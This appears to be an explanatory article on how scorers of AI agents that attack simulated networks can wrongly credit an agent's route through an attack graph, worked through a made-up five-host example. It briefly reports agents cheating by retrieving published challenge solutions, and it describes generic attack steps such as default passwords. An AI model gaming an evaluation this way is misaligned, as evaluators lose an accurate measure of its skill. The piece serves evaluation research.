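# Misattribution errors when crediting AI agents' routes through attack graphs

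## How an agent's route is scored, and how the credit can be wrong

In tests of AI agents that attack computer networks, misattribution means crediting an agent's progress to an attack step, or to an agent, that did not produce it. In these agents, a large language model chooses commands, reads the results and chooses again. AI developers, government institutes and security firms run them on simulated networks to find out what the underlying models can do. Many of these evaluators want to know how an agent got in as well as whether it did, so they compare its route with a diagram of the routes they expected. The comparison goes wrong when the access came from something else, such as a factory password left in place by mistake. Researchers have reported several cases of unexpected access, but no published study appears to have measured how often it led to wrong credit.

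### Ranges, graphs and records

The simulated network is a cyber range. According to *Cyber Ranges*, a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards institute, ranges imitate an organisation's local network, systems, tools and applications, and connect them to a simulated internet. Students and security staff practise on ranges, and AI agents can attack them without hurting anyone. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 ranges, each with 22 to 50 hosts (individual machines on the network). One copies the network of the credit bureau Equifax, from which attackers stole personal data in 2017.

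An attack graph is a diagram of how an attacker can move through a network. Its nodes are states of access, such as "controls the web server", and its edges are the actions that lead from one state to the next. Singer and colleagues formally define an attack graph as these states and actions, together with the states where the attacker may start and the states that count as goals. A successful path is a sequence of states that includes every goal state.

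Under that definition, the two end points identify an edge, and the commands that carry it out are specified separately. For scoring, a safer definition includes the means, so that an edge has three parts: the access it starts from, the means used, and the access it gives. Logging in to a file server with a stolen password and breaking into it through a software flaw are then different edges, even though they join the same two states.

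The reference graph is the attack graph that evaluators draw up in advance and score against. Singer and colleagues made one by hand for each network, together with a minimal list of commands needed to complete the attack. The Equifax copy alone needs 246 tasks to reach all of its critical data. They also wrote a program to confirm that every network has a valid path to each goal. This check can show that the intended path works, but it cannot rule out other paths. A step that works in the range but is missing from the reference graph is called an unmodelled edge.

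A run is one attempt by one agent at one range, from start to stop. The run record is everything the evaluators keep from the run: commands, outputs, host logs and the scorer's decisions. The scorer decides which edges the agent gets credit for, and may be a person, a script or another language model.

Scorers use different kinds of evidence. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures progress through a network by checking each host for marker files, which are kept in one place for ordinary access and another for administrator access. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) counts captured flags (secret strings hidden on the target machines) or, where a range has no flags, the hosts that the attacker controls completely. Markers and flags are good evidence that an agent reached a host, but poor evidence of how it got there.

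Other scorers look at what the agent did. Singer and colleagues stored the output of each command in their reference solution and searched the agent's output for matching keywords. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) combined saved run data with a structured reading of the full transcripts, rather than relying on the model's own account of what it had achieved. It accepted any valid route because the aim was to measure how far the agent got. That is a reasonable way around the problem for an evaluator who only wants to measure progress, but it doesn't help one who wants to identify the steps the agent took.

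### Why evaluators want the steps

A pass-or-fail score leaves out most of what happens in a long attack. An agent that takes over three of four machines and then stalls gets the same zero as one that never got in. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing (attacking a network, with permission, to find its weaknesses), describes a shift from measuring results to measuring process. Researchers split an attack into stages and calculate a success rate for each; one framework in the review uses 11 strict milestones. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) sets reference milestones for each of 20 tasks built on publicly known flaws. The researchers map these milestones onto five phases, from discovering the target to verifying the result, to see in which phase an agent failed.

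Misattribution also matters because credit for a step is a claim about a particular skill, so crediting the wrong step credits the model with the wrong skill. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers, describes how it rates the difficulty of attack scenarios before any model attempts them. It rates each step separately so that evaluators can later see where a model succeeded or failed and which capability it showed there. A footnote explains that when a model moves from host to host, Irregular wants to know whether it can find the password in the network without setting off alarms, not whether it can log in to a remote machine once it has the password.

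Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which the firm labels a working draft, is a current example of a test with built-in routes. Irregular's staff study real incidents, extract the attackers' decisions and constraints, and turn these into attack trees. An attack tree is closely related to an attack graph, with the goal at the root and a branch for each way of reaching it. CyScenarioBench's trees also include each step's preconditions and dependencies. The staff then build new networks to match the trees, and keep the networks private so that no model can have been trained on them.

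The benchmark has three levels. A task-level test covers a single skill. A path-level test covers the sequence of steps along one branch of a tree. A campaign-level test covers a full attack with several possible paths, obstacles, and uncertainty. Besides success, Irregular records wrong turns at a branch, plans that run into dead ends, departures from the best available policy, and how often a model makes or imagines a move that ought to be impossible between two states.

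An unmodelled edge could distort that last measure. Suppose a model reaches a host by a step that works but isn't in the tree. A scorer might log the move as the model's error because it is impossible according to the tree, or might assume that the model took the usual steps in between and credit those. Both outcomes are inferences from the design. Irregular reports neither, and its article gives no rule for this case. The target networks also contain misconfigurations and ageing systems for realism, which probably makes it harder to be sure that a tree lists every route.

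Success rates on the benchmark have risen quickly. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of the scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that this later OpenAI model solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 59%, with 9 of 10 scenarios solved at least once. A wrong edge would not change these figures, because they are success rates and not scores for the route. But as more models finish the scenarios, success rates will distinguish them less well, and evaluators will presumably rely more on the route each model took.

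### A route missing from the graph

A small made-up network shows how credit can be assigned wrongly. The agent starts outside the network, at S. The network contains a web server W, a backup server B, a file server F, a database D and a management server M. The goal G is a set of payroll records that M controls. The designers' reference graph has eight edges.

| Edge | Means the designers had in mind |
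|---|---|
| S-W | a flaw in the public web application |
| W-F | a file-server password stored on the web server |
| F-M | an administrator's key left among the shared files |
| M-G | the management server's own rights over the payroll records |
| W-B | a flaw in an outdated backup service |
| B-F | the account that the backup server uses to copy files |
| F-D | a database login inside a shared script |
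| D-M | an administrator's password stored in the database |

The shortest route, S-W-F-M-G, has four edges. An agent can also detour through the backup server (S-W-B-F-M-G) or the database (S-W-F-D-M-G). Each detour adds one edge, so a route that takes both has six. Every route passes through W because S-W is the only edge that leaves S.

Now suppose that the file server still accepts its default password, and that the designers don't know this. They left its login page reachable from outside because they thought no attacker would have a password at that point. The agent tries the default password from S and gets in. It then continues from F to M and G, as the designers expected. Its real route, S-F-M-G, has three edges, only two of which are in the reference graph.

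The scorer has evidence of attacker control on F, M and G. On the reference graph, an attacker must hold W before F, so the scorer infers that the route began with S-W and W-F. This inference is valid given the graph, but the graph is wrong because it omits a way to reach F without W. The agent therefore gets credit for four edges, two of which it never used, and the scorer treats this route as the shortest possible even though the real one was shorter. The agent is recorded as having broken into a web application and found a stored password, when it actually tried a factory default.

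Checking W would expose the mistake in this run, since the agent never touched it. The check would fail if the agent later went back from F and compromised W too, which is plausible because Liu and colleagues instruct agents to compromise as much of the range as they can. The hosts would then end in the same states as if the agent had entered through W, and the scorer could distinguish the two routes only from the order of events or the commands.

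Designers do miss edges. Liu and colleagues saw agents exploit real flaws that were not on the benchmark's list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a program for generating images. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026), software generated attack graphs for a set of hacking challenges, and on average 83.9% of the paths relied on exploits that the challenge designers did not intend. That figure is weak evidence of how many unmodelled edges a typical range has, because a path on a generated graph is a hypothesis and may not work. It does suggest how many possible paths a hand-drawn graph of the intended solution leaves out.

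### Where wrong credit comes from

The factory password is one of four sources of misattribution. Each gives an agent access in a way the scorer doesn't account for.

- Unintended default credentials are usernames and passwords that came with a product and that the designers neither planned as a way in nor removed. They create an edge such as S-F that works from the first minute of every run. Since the login itself is genuine, nothing on the host need look broken.
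- Leftover state is whatever an earlier run left behind that a later one can use: files, sessions, accounts or changed settings. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model took advantage of the progress a different model had made before it, saving time and money. RAND describes the access and not a scoring error, but a scorer who assumed a clean start would credit the second model with the first one's work.
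- Range misconfiguration is a fault in how the evaluators set up the simulated network, such as a missing firewall rule or an account with too many rights. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concerns a hardened range with no deliberately planted route, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news analysis of the test, a setup error gave the model a head start. On a range with a reference graph, a head start of that kind could pass for the opening edges.
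- Concurrent processes are other programs or agents that act on the range during the run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran defender agents that hardened machines while the attacker worked, and in some tests let one attacking agent recruit others. A scorer can then credit an agent with a door that a teammate opened, or judge its route by a graph that a defender has already put out of date.

### Missed steps and broken rules

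Misattribution is different from failing to detect a step, though the two are easy to confuse. If the agent exploits the web application and the scorer misses it, the record is incomplete but contains nothing false. Singer and colleagues acknowledge a risk of this kind in their keyword matching, because an agent might reach a state in some other way, without producing the expected words. They reviewed logs by hand to guard against this. Liu and colleagues accept some gaps on purpose. In their web tasks, the verifier matches the vulnerable address to the reference, so an agent earns no credit for a flaw of the right type in the wrong place. This prevents one flaw from being credited as another, but it leaves real attacks out of the score.

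Filling a gap in a route can cause a misattribution. In the factory-password run, the scorer fails to detect S-F, which alone would only deny the agent credit for one edge. The scorer then adds S-W and W-F to connect the route, and falsely credits the agent with both.

Whether the agent broke a rule is a separate question from whether its route was credited correctly. An agent that tries a factory password on a machine within its permitted targets may have done nothing wrong, since penetration testers do the same. Cheating also doesn't always produce a wrong edge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw their agents retrieve writeups, which are published solutions to a challenge. If an agent found a writeup for the example network and followed it through W, F and M to G, it would have used all four edges, and the scorer would be right to record that route even though the evaluators might well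 reject the run as evidence of skill.

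## Formal analysis: why one record can fit several edges

An edge in a reference graph describes the access an attacker needs, the means, and the access that results, and it applies to any attacker at any time. A step in a run also has a specific actor and time. Crediting an agent with an edge therefore asserts five facts: the starting access, the means, the resulting access, the actor and the time. Credit for W-F in the example network means that this agent, during this run, already controlled the web server and used the password stored there to get into the file server.

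If the run record lacks one of these facts, the scorer has to supply it, and the obvious source is the reference graph. Several different steps may fit the record equally well, but the scorer can credit only the ones the designers drew.

### What each kind of scorer observes

| Scorer | Starting access | Means | Resulting access | Actor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks host states or flags | no | no | yes | no | only that it came before the check |
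| Matches commands and outputs | the host, but not the account | command name and parameters | what the output reveals | the agent, for its own commands | order of commands |
| Language model reads the transcript | what the tool calls reveal | yes, except inside sub-agents | what the tool outputs reveal | the agent, but no one else on the range | order of tool calls |

A marker file from the file server proves little more than that someone had access to the server before the check. *From Assistant to Agent* deliberately scores by state, crediting any action that establishes the same state as a reference milestone, whatever tool or route the agent used. An agent's progress is the share of milestones it completed, and a successful run automatically gets full marks. Results don't count if the agent guessed them or reached them by a path unrelated to the assigned flaw. But an agent that exploited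 the right flaw and skipped a milestone on the way would presumably still get credit for that milestone.

Command matching gives the scorer more information. Singer and colleagues define a command as a function that takes a host, a command name and parameters, and returns an output. The host shows where the agent ran the command, but not which account it held there. The definition also doesn't cover other programs running on the range at the same time.

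A language model that reads the whole transcript can use the context around each command. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge of this kind for penetration-testing agents. The judge answers yes-or-no questions about a run, using search tools to navigate a transcript of prompts, tool calls and responses that averages 138 tool calls. If one of the tools is itself an agent, only its final response appears, so the judge can't see how that sub-agent got in. Some questions also don't ask which method the agent used. One sample requirement is that the agent move from a named user's account to the domain controller, the server that manages logins for a Windows network, and a "yes" confirms that it did so but not how.

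Other judges compare meanings. *CyberClear* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents reconstruct attacks, instructs its judge to count a step as covered when the actor's role, the action, the target's role and the overall meaning agree, even if the names differ. This is sensible when two accounts describe one event in different words, but the criteria do not include starting access. W-F and B-F can both be described as "the attacker logs in to the file server with credentials found on another server", so a judge following these instructions could accept either for the other.

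### The possible errors

Suppose the scorer is correct about the resulting access, and the agent did control the file server. The scorer can still be wrong about any of the other four facts, and each mistake produces a different error when the scorer credits W-F.

The means is wrong if the agent controlled the web server but logged in to the file server from there with the factory-default password. The starting point is wrong if the agent read the file-server password from a copy on the backup server. The actor is wrong if a teammate used the stored password and the agent took over the open session. The time is wrong if the session had been open since yesterday's run, even if the same model opened it in the same way.

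A forced match is a different kind of error, in which the agent's real step has no edge in the reference graph and the scorer assigns it to the nearest one. In the factory-password run, the scorer records S-F as W-F, which gets both the starting access and the means wrong. Better evidence wouldn't necessarily help, because a scorer could read the login in full and still have no correct edge to choose, so the instructions have to allow the answer "none of these".

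In *DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging groups of cooperating AI agents, the judge marks each reference milestone as achieved, partial or missed. In a separate section, it then records whether the agent explored a new path, whether that path was viable and whether it worked. A new path has to be a different method, so a small detour doesn't count. Scorers of attack routes could copy this format directly and record S-F in the separate section.

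### Incalmo's matching rule, step by step

Singer and colleagues analysed logs to find out why earlier attack systems failed on their ranges. They describe their method in enough detail to try it on the example network, although they were not scoring routes.

They first used keywords from their reference solutions to find the tasks the agent had completed. According to a footnote, most of the ranges have only one successful attack path.

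The next stage took a lot of manual work, so the researchers limited it to the two ranges where the strongest earlier system had done best. They tagged a task as irrelevant if its command name and host did not appear in any command in the reference solution. They inspected the results by hand to make sure they hadn't dismissed an alternative solution. Of the remaining tasks, they counted one as correctly implemented if it had the right parameters and no syntax errors. Depending on the model and the range, 47–90% of the system's tasks were irrelevant, and it implemented 6–41% of the relevant ones incorrectly.

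To open S-F, the agent ran a login program on its own machine, with the file server's address and the factory password as parameters. Suppose the reference solution runs that program only on the web server, where the attacker uses the stored password. If the rule requires the name and host to appear together in one reference command, the login is irrelevant, because no reference command runs that program on the attacker's machine. If the rule only requires either to appear somewhere, the login passes this stage but fails the parameter check, because the factory password is not the one in the reference solution. Under both readings, a command that gave the agent access to the file server counts as a mistake.

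A successful login to the file server produces much the same output whichever password is used, so the output of S-F could match the keywords stored for W-F. The command would then be irrelevant under the tagging rule but earn credit under keyword matching for W-F, the edge it replaced.

Only the inspection by hand can prevent both errors, and it depends on the reviewer recognising an alternative, which may be hard. Singer and colleagues list brute-force guessing of login passwords and searching for misconfigured files as examples of irrelevant behaviour. These were probably dead ends on their ranges, but on a range with a forgotten default password, an agent would find the unmodelled edge by guessing.

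### Matching findings to a list of known flaws

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, use a more flexible method to score the flaws that an agent reports, not the route it takes. For each known flaw in the target, they write an entry that can include a name, a category and a description. A language model compares each of the agent's findings with every entry and may propose several matches for one finding. An algorithm then computes a maximum bipartite matching, which pairs as many findings with entries as possible while using each at most once, so an agent can't get credit twice by reporting the same flaw in two ways.

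Conde and colleagues warn that the entries need careful wording. An overly specific entry can contain an assumption about how an agent will find the flaw, and the judge may then reject a valid finding reached by a different path. If an entry is too general, it is hard to tell whether a finding matches that flaw or only the broader class.

General entries can lead to undeserved credit when the algorithm maximizes the number of pairs. Suppose the list for the example network has two vague entries. "Exposed file-server password" is meant for the password stored on the web server, and "poor handling of credentials on the file server" is meant for the administrator's key among the shared files. The agent reports the stored password and the factory default. It should get one credit, because the first flaw is on the list and the second is real but missing from it. But the judge might reasonably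 think that the factory default fits both entries. The algorithm then pairs the stored password with the first entry and the factory default with the second, which credits the agent with finding an administrator's key that it never saw.

To keep the list accurate, Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review unmatched findings and add the real flaws among them. In the made-up case, the factory default has a match, so that review would not include it. The experts might still catch it, because the protocol also has them review entries that consistently match several findings. An evaluator who used this method for routes would need both reviews, and would also need to check the order of the steps, which a list of findings doesn't contain.

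### Why the wrong label fits better

Process mining, a field that studies how organisations work by analysing the event logs of their software, has a standard way to compare a record with a model. It is called alignment, and van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, set out its mathematics. An alignment puts the recorded steps beside one complete route through the model and allows three moves:

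- The record and the model take the same step, at a cost of 0.
- The record contains a step that the model doesn't take, at a cost of 1.
- The model takes a step that is missing from the record, at a cost of 1.

The best alignment is the one with the lowest total cost. Under the standard costs, pairing two steps with different labels has a cost high enough to rule the alignment out.

In the factory-password run, an accurate record reads S-F, F-M, M-G. The closest route in the reference graph is S-W, W-F, F-M, M-G. The last two steps match. S-F appears only in the record, and S-W and W-F appear only in the reference route, so the cost is 3. If the scorer relabels S-F as W-F, three steps match and only S-W is missing from the record, so the cost falls to 1.

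Van der Aalst and colleagues also convert cost into a fitness score between 0 and 1. For a single run, the score is 1 minus the ratio of the cost to the worst possible cost. The worst possible cost is the number of recorded steps plus the number of steps in the model's shortest route. The honest record scores 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. The table compares it with three less honest versions.

| What the scorer does with S-F | Steps in the record | Cost | Fitness |
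|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | S-F, F-M, M-G | 3 | 0.57 |
| Deletes it | F-M, M-G | 2 | 0.67 |
| Relabels it as W-F | W-F, F-M, M-G | 1 | 0.86 |
| Relabels it as W-F and adds S-W | S-W, W-F, F-M, M-G | 0 | 1.00 |

Each incorrect label improves the fit, and the route in which every label is wrong fits perfectly. The graph is wrong in this case, so an evaluator who took good fit as a sign of correct labels would rank the routes in reverse order of accuracy.

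The error also depends on how events are labeled before alignment. Van der Aalst and colleagues state an important assumption, that the relationship between recorded events and model activities is already known. This is often reasonable in process mining, since the software that handles an insurance claim records each activity by name. An attack log contains commands and connections, so someone has to decide that a certain login was W-F before alignment can begin.

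The choice of costs can also cause misattribution. Van der Aalst and colleagues allow analysts to set a moderate cost for pairing similar activities, and give 0.8 as an example for two ways of examining a request. An evaluator might likewise treat S-F and W-F as similar because both are logins to the file server. The alignment that pairs them costs 1 for the missing S-W plus the pairing cost. If the pairing cost is 0.8, the total is 1.8, compared with 3 for the alignment that doesn't force the match. Any pairing cost below 2 gives the forced match the lowest total.

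In *History-based Construction of Alignments for Conformance Checking*, Alizadeh, de Leoni and Zannone object to assuming that the lowest-cost explanation is what happened. They describe this assumption as an application of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, and note that analysts choose the costs by judgement. In their example about Italian traffic fines, one reasonable set of costs implies that a record is missing a notification step, while another implies that the last two events in the same record should not have occurred.

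Alizadeh and colleagues solve this by deriving the costs from past cases that followed the model, so that likely steps have low costs and unlikely ones have high costs. This works well for offices that process thousands of similar fines. I don't expect it to help with unmodelled edges, because past runs that followed the reference graph contain no examples of them. Alizadeh and colleagues also filter out recorded activities that the model lacks, which is the case in the second row of the table.

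A more promising approach is to leave the label open. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst, 2020) lets an event have a set of possible activities, a range of possible times and a set of possible cases, and an event can also be marked as one that may not have happened. The method calculates the best and worst fit over all the possibilities. If the scorer knows only that the login was either S-F or W-F, the cost for the example run lies between 1 and 3. If each run is a case, the scorer can also record that a session that might be left over from yesterday belongs to one of two cases, without guessing which.

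### Two attempts that could each have worked

Sometimes the record contains two attempts that could each have opened the same session. A natural way to choose between them is the "but for" test, which courts use to decide whether an act caused an injury by asking whether the injury would have happened without it. The scorer would ask whether the agent would have reached the file server without a given step.

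The test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it has two sufficient causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match, each enough to start the fire. If either had been absent, the other would still have burned the forest, so under the test, neither counts as a cause. On a range, this could happen if an agent and its teammate each changed a different setting, either change was enough to let the session open, and both were in place when it opened.

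Preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and keeps a second from operating, is a different problem with the same symptom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the case of two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing this, holds his fire. The first assassin caused the death, yet the dictator would have died even if she had not fired.

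Preemption is likely to be common among capable agents. Suppose an agent tries the factory password, gets in, and never looks for the stored one. If the factory password had failed, the agent would have gone through the web server and reached the file server anyway. By the "but for" test, the factory password made no difference, although it was the only thing the agent used. The more alternative routes an agent can find, the more often the test will give this result.

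The philosopher David Lewis dealt with preemption by looking at the events between cause and effect. Once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already held his fire, so the death depends on that bullet. The equivalent on a range is a record of the particular session, including the account that opened it and the address it came from. The agent could have gained "access to the file server" in several ways, but a session that the factory account opened from the agent's own machine could not have come from W-F. Replaying the run with one route closed is another way to test a cause, but the test has to allow for other routes the agent could take.

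True overdetermination has no such hidden answer. Later definitions of causation allow for it by testing what would happen with other facts held fixed. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the fire depends on the lightning if the arsonist drops no match, and on the match if there is no lightning, so both are causes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a later version of the definition, which holds other facts only at the values they actually had. Under this version, neither of the two changed settings is a cause alone, but the two together are. The definitions describe the case differently, but neither supports giving one agent all the credit.

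### How much a reference graph can leave out

The risk of a forced match depends on how many working steps the reference graph lacks. One of Conde and colleagues' targets is a hacking challenge that evaluators normally score by whether the agent captures one flag. Over repeated experiments, security researchers listed 20 vulnerabilities in it. A graph of the official solution would contain few of them, although 20 is not a count of missing edges because not all of the vulnerabilities would help an attacker reach the flag.

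Building the graph automatically does not solve the problem. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) fed the results of three security scanners into a logic program that derives attack paths using rules written with help from language models. They reported a mean vulnerability coverage of 53.7% on 54 web challenges.

Stevanovic and Wachter labelled each challenge with the classes of vulnerability needed to solve it, based on its source code and published solutions. That figure, coverage, is the fraction of those classes that appear in at least one generated path. It is a cruder measure than the share of real attack steps that the graphs contained, because a class such as "authentication bypass" can count as covered even if the path has the wrong starting point or puts the steps in the wrong order.

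The graphs covered every required class in 28 challenges, half of the required classes in 2, and none in 24, for an average of 53.7%. Only four challenges needed more than one class, so this average is close to the share of challenges for which the graph mentioned the right kind of flaw at all. It isn't direct evidence about hand-drawn graphs, which should at least contain the solution their designers had in mind.

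For a scorer, the 24 failures matter more than the average. The program produced at least one path to the goal for every challenge, including those 24. If an agent solved one of the 24 as the challenge's designers intended, it would have used a kind of flaw that appears on none of the graph's paths. A scorer who had to match the agent's steps to that graph would still find a complete path to credit it with, but one the agent did not take.

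## Formal analysis: what a wrong edge does to coverage and path-optimality scores

Once a scorer has decided which edges to credit, an evaluator can turn them into a number in several ways, and the same wrong edge can raise one number and lower another. Edge coverage is the share of the reference graph that the agent used:

edge coverage = reference edges credited to the agent / all edges in the reference graph

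Path optimality compares the agent's route with the best route on the graph:

path optimality = L* / L

L is the length of the credited route, and L* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal in the reference graph. Length can be measured as the number of edges or the sum of their weights.

Scores that resemble coverage are still fairly rare. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) found that only four of 19 benchmarks give partial credit for milestones or stages. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) splits each of ten hacking challenges into checkpoints taken from a published solution and scores an agent by how many it completes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots the average number of steps, out of 32, that models complete on a simulated corporate network.

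Path optimality has a close relative in robot navigation. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a measure called success weighted by path length, or SPL. In the notation above, the score for one run is

SPL = S × L* / max(L, L*)

where S is 1 if the robot reached the goal and 0 if it didn't. The final score is the average over all runs. A robot that succeeds half the time by the best path scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary.

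The max in the formula caps the score at 1. The cap is reasonable for robots, which can succeed after traveling slightly less than the shortest distance to the goal. Anderson and colleagues count a run as successful if the robot stops within a set distance of the goal, by default twice its width. In an attack graph with whole edges, a route shorter than L* usually means the graph or the credit is wrong.

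### Comparing a trainee's graph with an instructor's

The closest work on scoring routes through a cyber range studied human trainees. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Trainee Performance in Cyber Range Exercises* (Andreolini, Colacino and colleagues, 2020) aims to explain why trainees succeeded. A dashboard of completed goals doesn't show whether a trainee carried out a clean attack, made a lucky guess, or used traces left by an earlier player.

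In their framework, an instructor draws a reference graph, and software builds a second graph of what the trainee did. The software collects commands, browsing history and network events and sorts them by time. If an event matches an edge in the reference graph, the software adds that edge to the trainee's graph, along with the state it leads to. If nothing matches, it adds an edge to a dummy state, which marks an error on the way to the next expected state.

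Andreolini and colleagues propose several scores for comparing the two graphs. The table shows three of these scores for the example network, assuming the record of the route is accurate.

| Formula | Planned route, S-W-F-M-G | Factory-password route, S-F-M-G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / length of the trainee's shortest route | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| length of the trainee's shortest route / length of the reference's shortest route | 4/4 | 3/4 |
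| edges in both graphs / edges in either graph | 4/8 | 2/9 |

The shortcut raises an agent's score under the first formula. The second is meant to measure progress towards the goal, so an agent that finished in three steps scores the same as one that stopped a step short. The shortcut lowers the third score, edge overlap, in two ways, because the agent skipped planned edges and also used one that isn't in the reference graph. In the full framework, Andreolini and colleagues average the progress measure with a speed measure, and edge overlap with state overlap. They also combine scores from separate parts of an exercise.

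The scores were tested on three trainees in three exercises. In the web exercise, a junior and a senior tester both finished and got 0.33 from the first formula, but the junior's overlap score was 0.51 and the senior's was 0.75, because the junior had made more mistakes. In the red-team exercise, where trainees could choose their own methods, the senior tester reached every goal but got only 0.86 for overlap of states. Three people are too few to show which score is best, but the results show that the choice of score matters.

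If a trainee reaches the goal by a route that the instructor didn't foresee, the framework's software goes back to the latest dummy state and links, in chronological order, the events that led there. It can't distinguish the events that worked from those that failed. If the agent had tried ten wrong passwords before the factory default, the reconstructed route would contain all eleven attempts. Andreolini and colleagues sensibly use these reconstructions to help instructors improve the reference graph, and don't compute scores from them.

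Edge overlap can also give an efficient agent a low score even when every edge is credited correctly. An agent that follows the planned route perfectly gets only 4/8 on the example network, because the graph includes detours that it had no reason to take. *Evaluating Trainees in Large Cyber Exercises* (Artioli, Andreolini and colleagues, 2024) found that this gets worse as networks grow. It simulated experts and beginners on random networks of 5 to 60 hosts and judged the overlap score unusable from about 15 hosts. In one simulated exercise with 50 hosts, an expert who finished by the shortest path scored 0.035, while a beginner who wandered along nine edges and never finished scored 0.07.

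Artioli and colleagues suggest splitting a large exercise into a small graph for each challenge and a global graph that connects them. On the global graph they use L*/L and give 0 to anyone who doesn't finish, so the expert scores 1 and the beginner 0. Edge coverage, like overlap, increases with detours. On the example network, the route that takes both detours covers 6/8 of the edges, while the direct route covers 4/8. Anderson and colleagues suggest coverage as a measure of exploration, which seems to be the right use for it.

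### One route, four scores

The table scores the factory-password route, S-F-M-G, in four ways. On the original reference graph, L* is 4.

| What the scorer does | Edges credited | Edge coverage | L*/L | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in missing predecessors | S-W, W-F, F-M, M-G | 4/8 | 4/4 = 1 | 1 |
| Credits only exact matches | F-M, M-G | 2/8 | no connected route | no connected route |
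| Picks the nearest edge | W-F, F-M, M-G | 3/8 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Adds S-F to the graph | S-F, F-M, M-G | 3/9 | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |

These figures hold if every edge counts equally, S-F is the only working edge missing from the graph, and the scorer identifies F-M and M-G correctly. They also depend on the nearest-edge scorer counting the credited edges without checking that they connect to S.

Filling in predecessors is tempting when attack steps normally come in a fixed order. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) defines eleven milestones, and an agent typically must complete each of the first nine before moving on to the next. The researchers judge the milestones by hand, so they can notice a skipped one, which a script that assumed the order always held would miss.

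In the example, filling in predecessors produces an optimality score of 1, the same as the score on the corrected graph. The scorer made the agent's route one edge too long and the designers made the shortest route one edge too long, so the errors happen to cancel. An evaluator who checked only the final score would miss that half of the credited edges are false.

The strict scorer's output contains no false claims, but it is hard to use. The agent reached the payroll records, yet the credited edges don't connect them to the starting point. If the evaluator treats a missing route as a failure, one edge lowers the optimality score from 1 to 0. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar weakness in SPL. A robot that stops just outside the target area scores 0, so small differences between runs can make the average vary a lot.

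*GARAGE* (2026), which evaluates attack paths written by language models, applies an even stricter "cascade failure" rule, under which one invalid step makes every later step fail too. Applied to this run, the rule would treat S-F as invalid and give no credit for F-M or M-G, so coverage would be 0. The rule makes sense for a written plan, because a step that can't work leaves the attacker stuck. But in this run the agent did get to the file server, so the rule would give it no credit for later steps that it took.

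The nearest-edge scorer's error is visible in uncapped scores. No route on a complete graph can be shorter than the shortest one, so a score of 4/3 must come from a mistake in the graph or the credit. The cap turns 4/3 into an ordinary perfect score. An evaluator who wants capped scores for a league table should therefore also keep the uncapped ones and investigate any run above 1. This check wouldn't catch the scorer that fills in predecessors, since its ratio is exactly 1.

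Scoring by outcome can have much the same effect as picking the nearest edge. Al-Kaswan and colleagues use a judge that decides whether an agent obtained access or recovered a file, whatever tool the agent used. If the planned route in the example had one checkpoint for each of W, F, M and G, such a judge would presumably credit F, M and G. Al-Kaswan and colleagues say each of their challenges has a single solution path, and they saw no alternative routes in their manual evaluation. They also warn that a published solution may describe only one of several routes, and recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route.

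Adding S-F to the graph gives the most accurate account of this run, but it also changes other agents' scores. Suppose another agent had earlier taken the planned route, S-W-F-M-G. Its coverage falls from 4/8 to 4/9 and its optimality from 1 to 3/4, although its run hasn't changed. The old optimality score was too high because the designers hadn't noticed that a shorter route existed.

Evaluators who correct a graph also have to rescore the old runs, or two agents with identical routes will get different scores depending on when they were tested. In *Evaluating Two Approaches to Assessing Student Progress in Cybersecurity Exercises* (2021), Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues recognise that a correct but unexpected solution can be marked as an error if the reference graph is incomplete. Their software lets an instructor update the graph and regenerate the results from students' saved commands.

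### When a wrong edge raises or lowers a score

Coverage goes up when the scorer credits a reference edge that the agent didn't use, and down when it misses one that the agent did use. A single false edge changes coverage less on a larger graph, adding 12.5 percentage points on the example network and about 3 on a graph with 32 edges. But a scorer that fills in predecessors credits every edge the agent skipped. If a forgotten password let an agent skip 12 of 32 edges, the false credit would add 37.5 points.

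Path optimality goes up if the credited route is too short or if L* is too long, and down if the credited route is too long. Suppose the designers had known about the factory password and put S-F in the graph, making L* 3. If the agent took the shortest route and later broke into W as well, a scorer that checked only host states might credit the four-edge route and give the agent 3/4.

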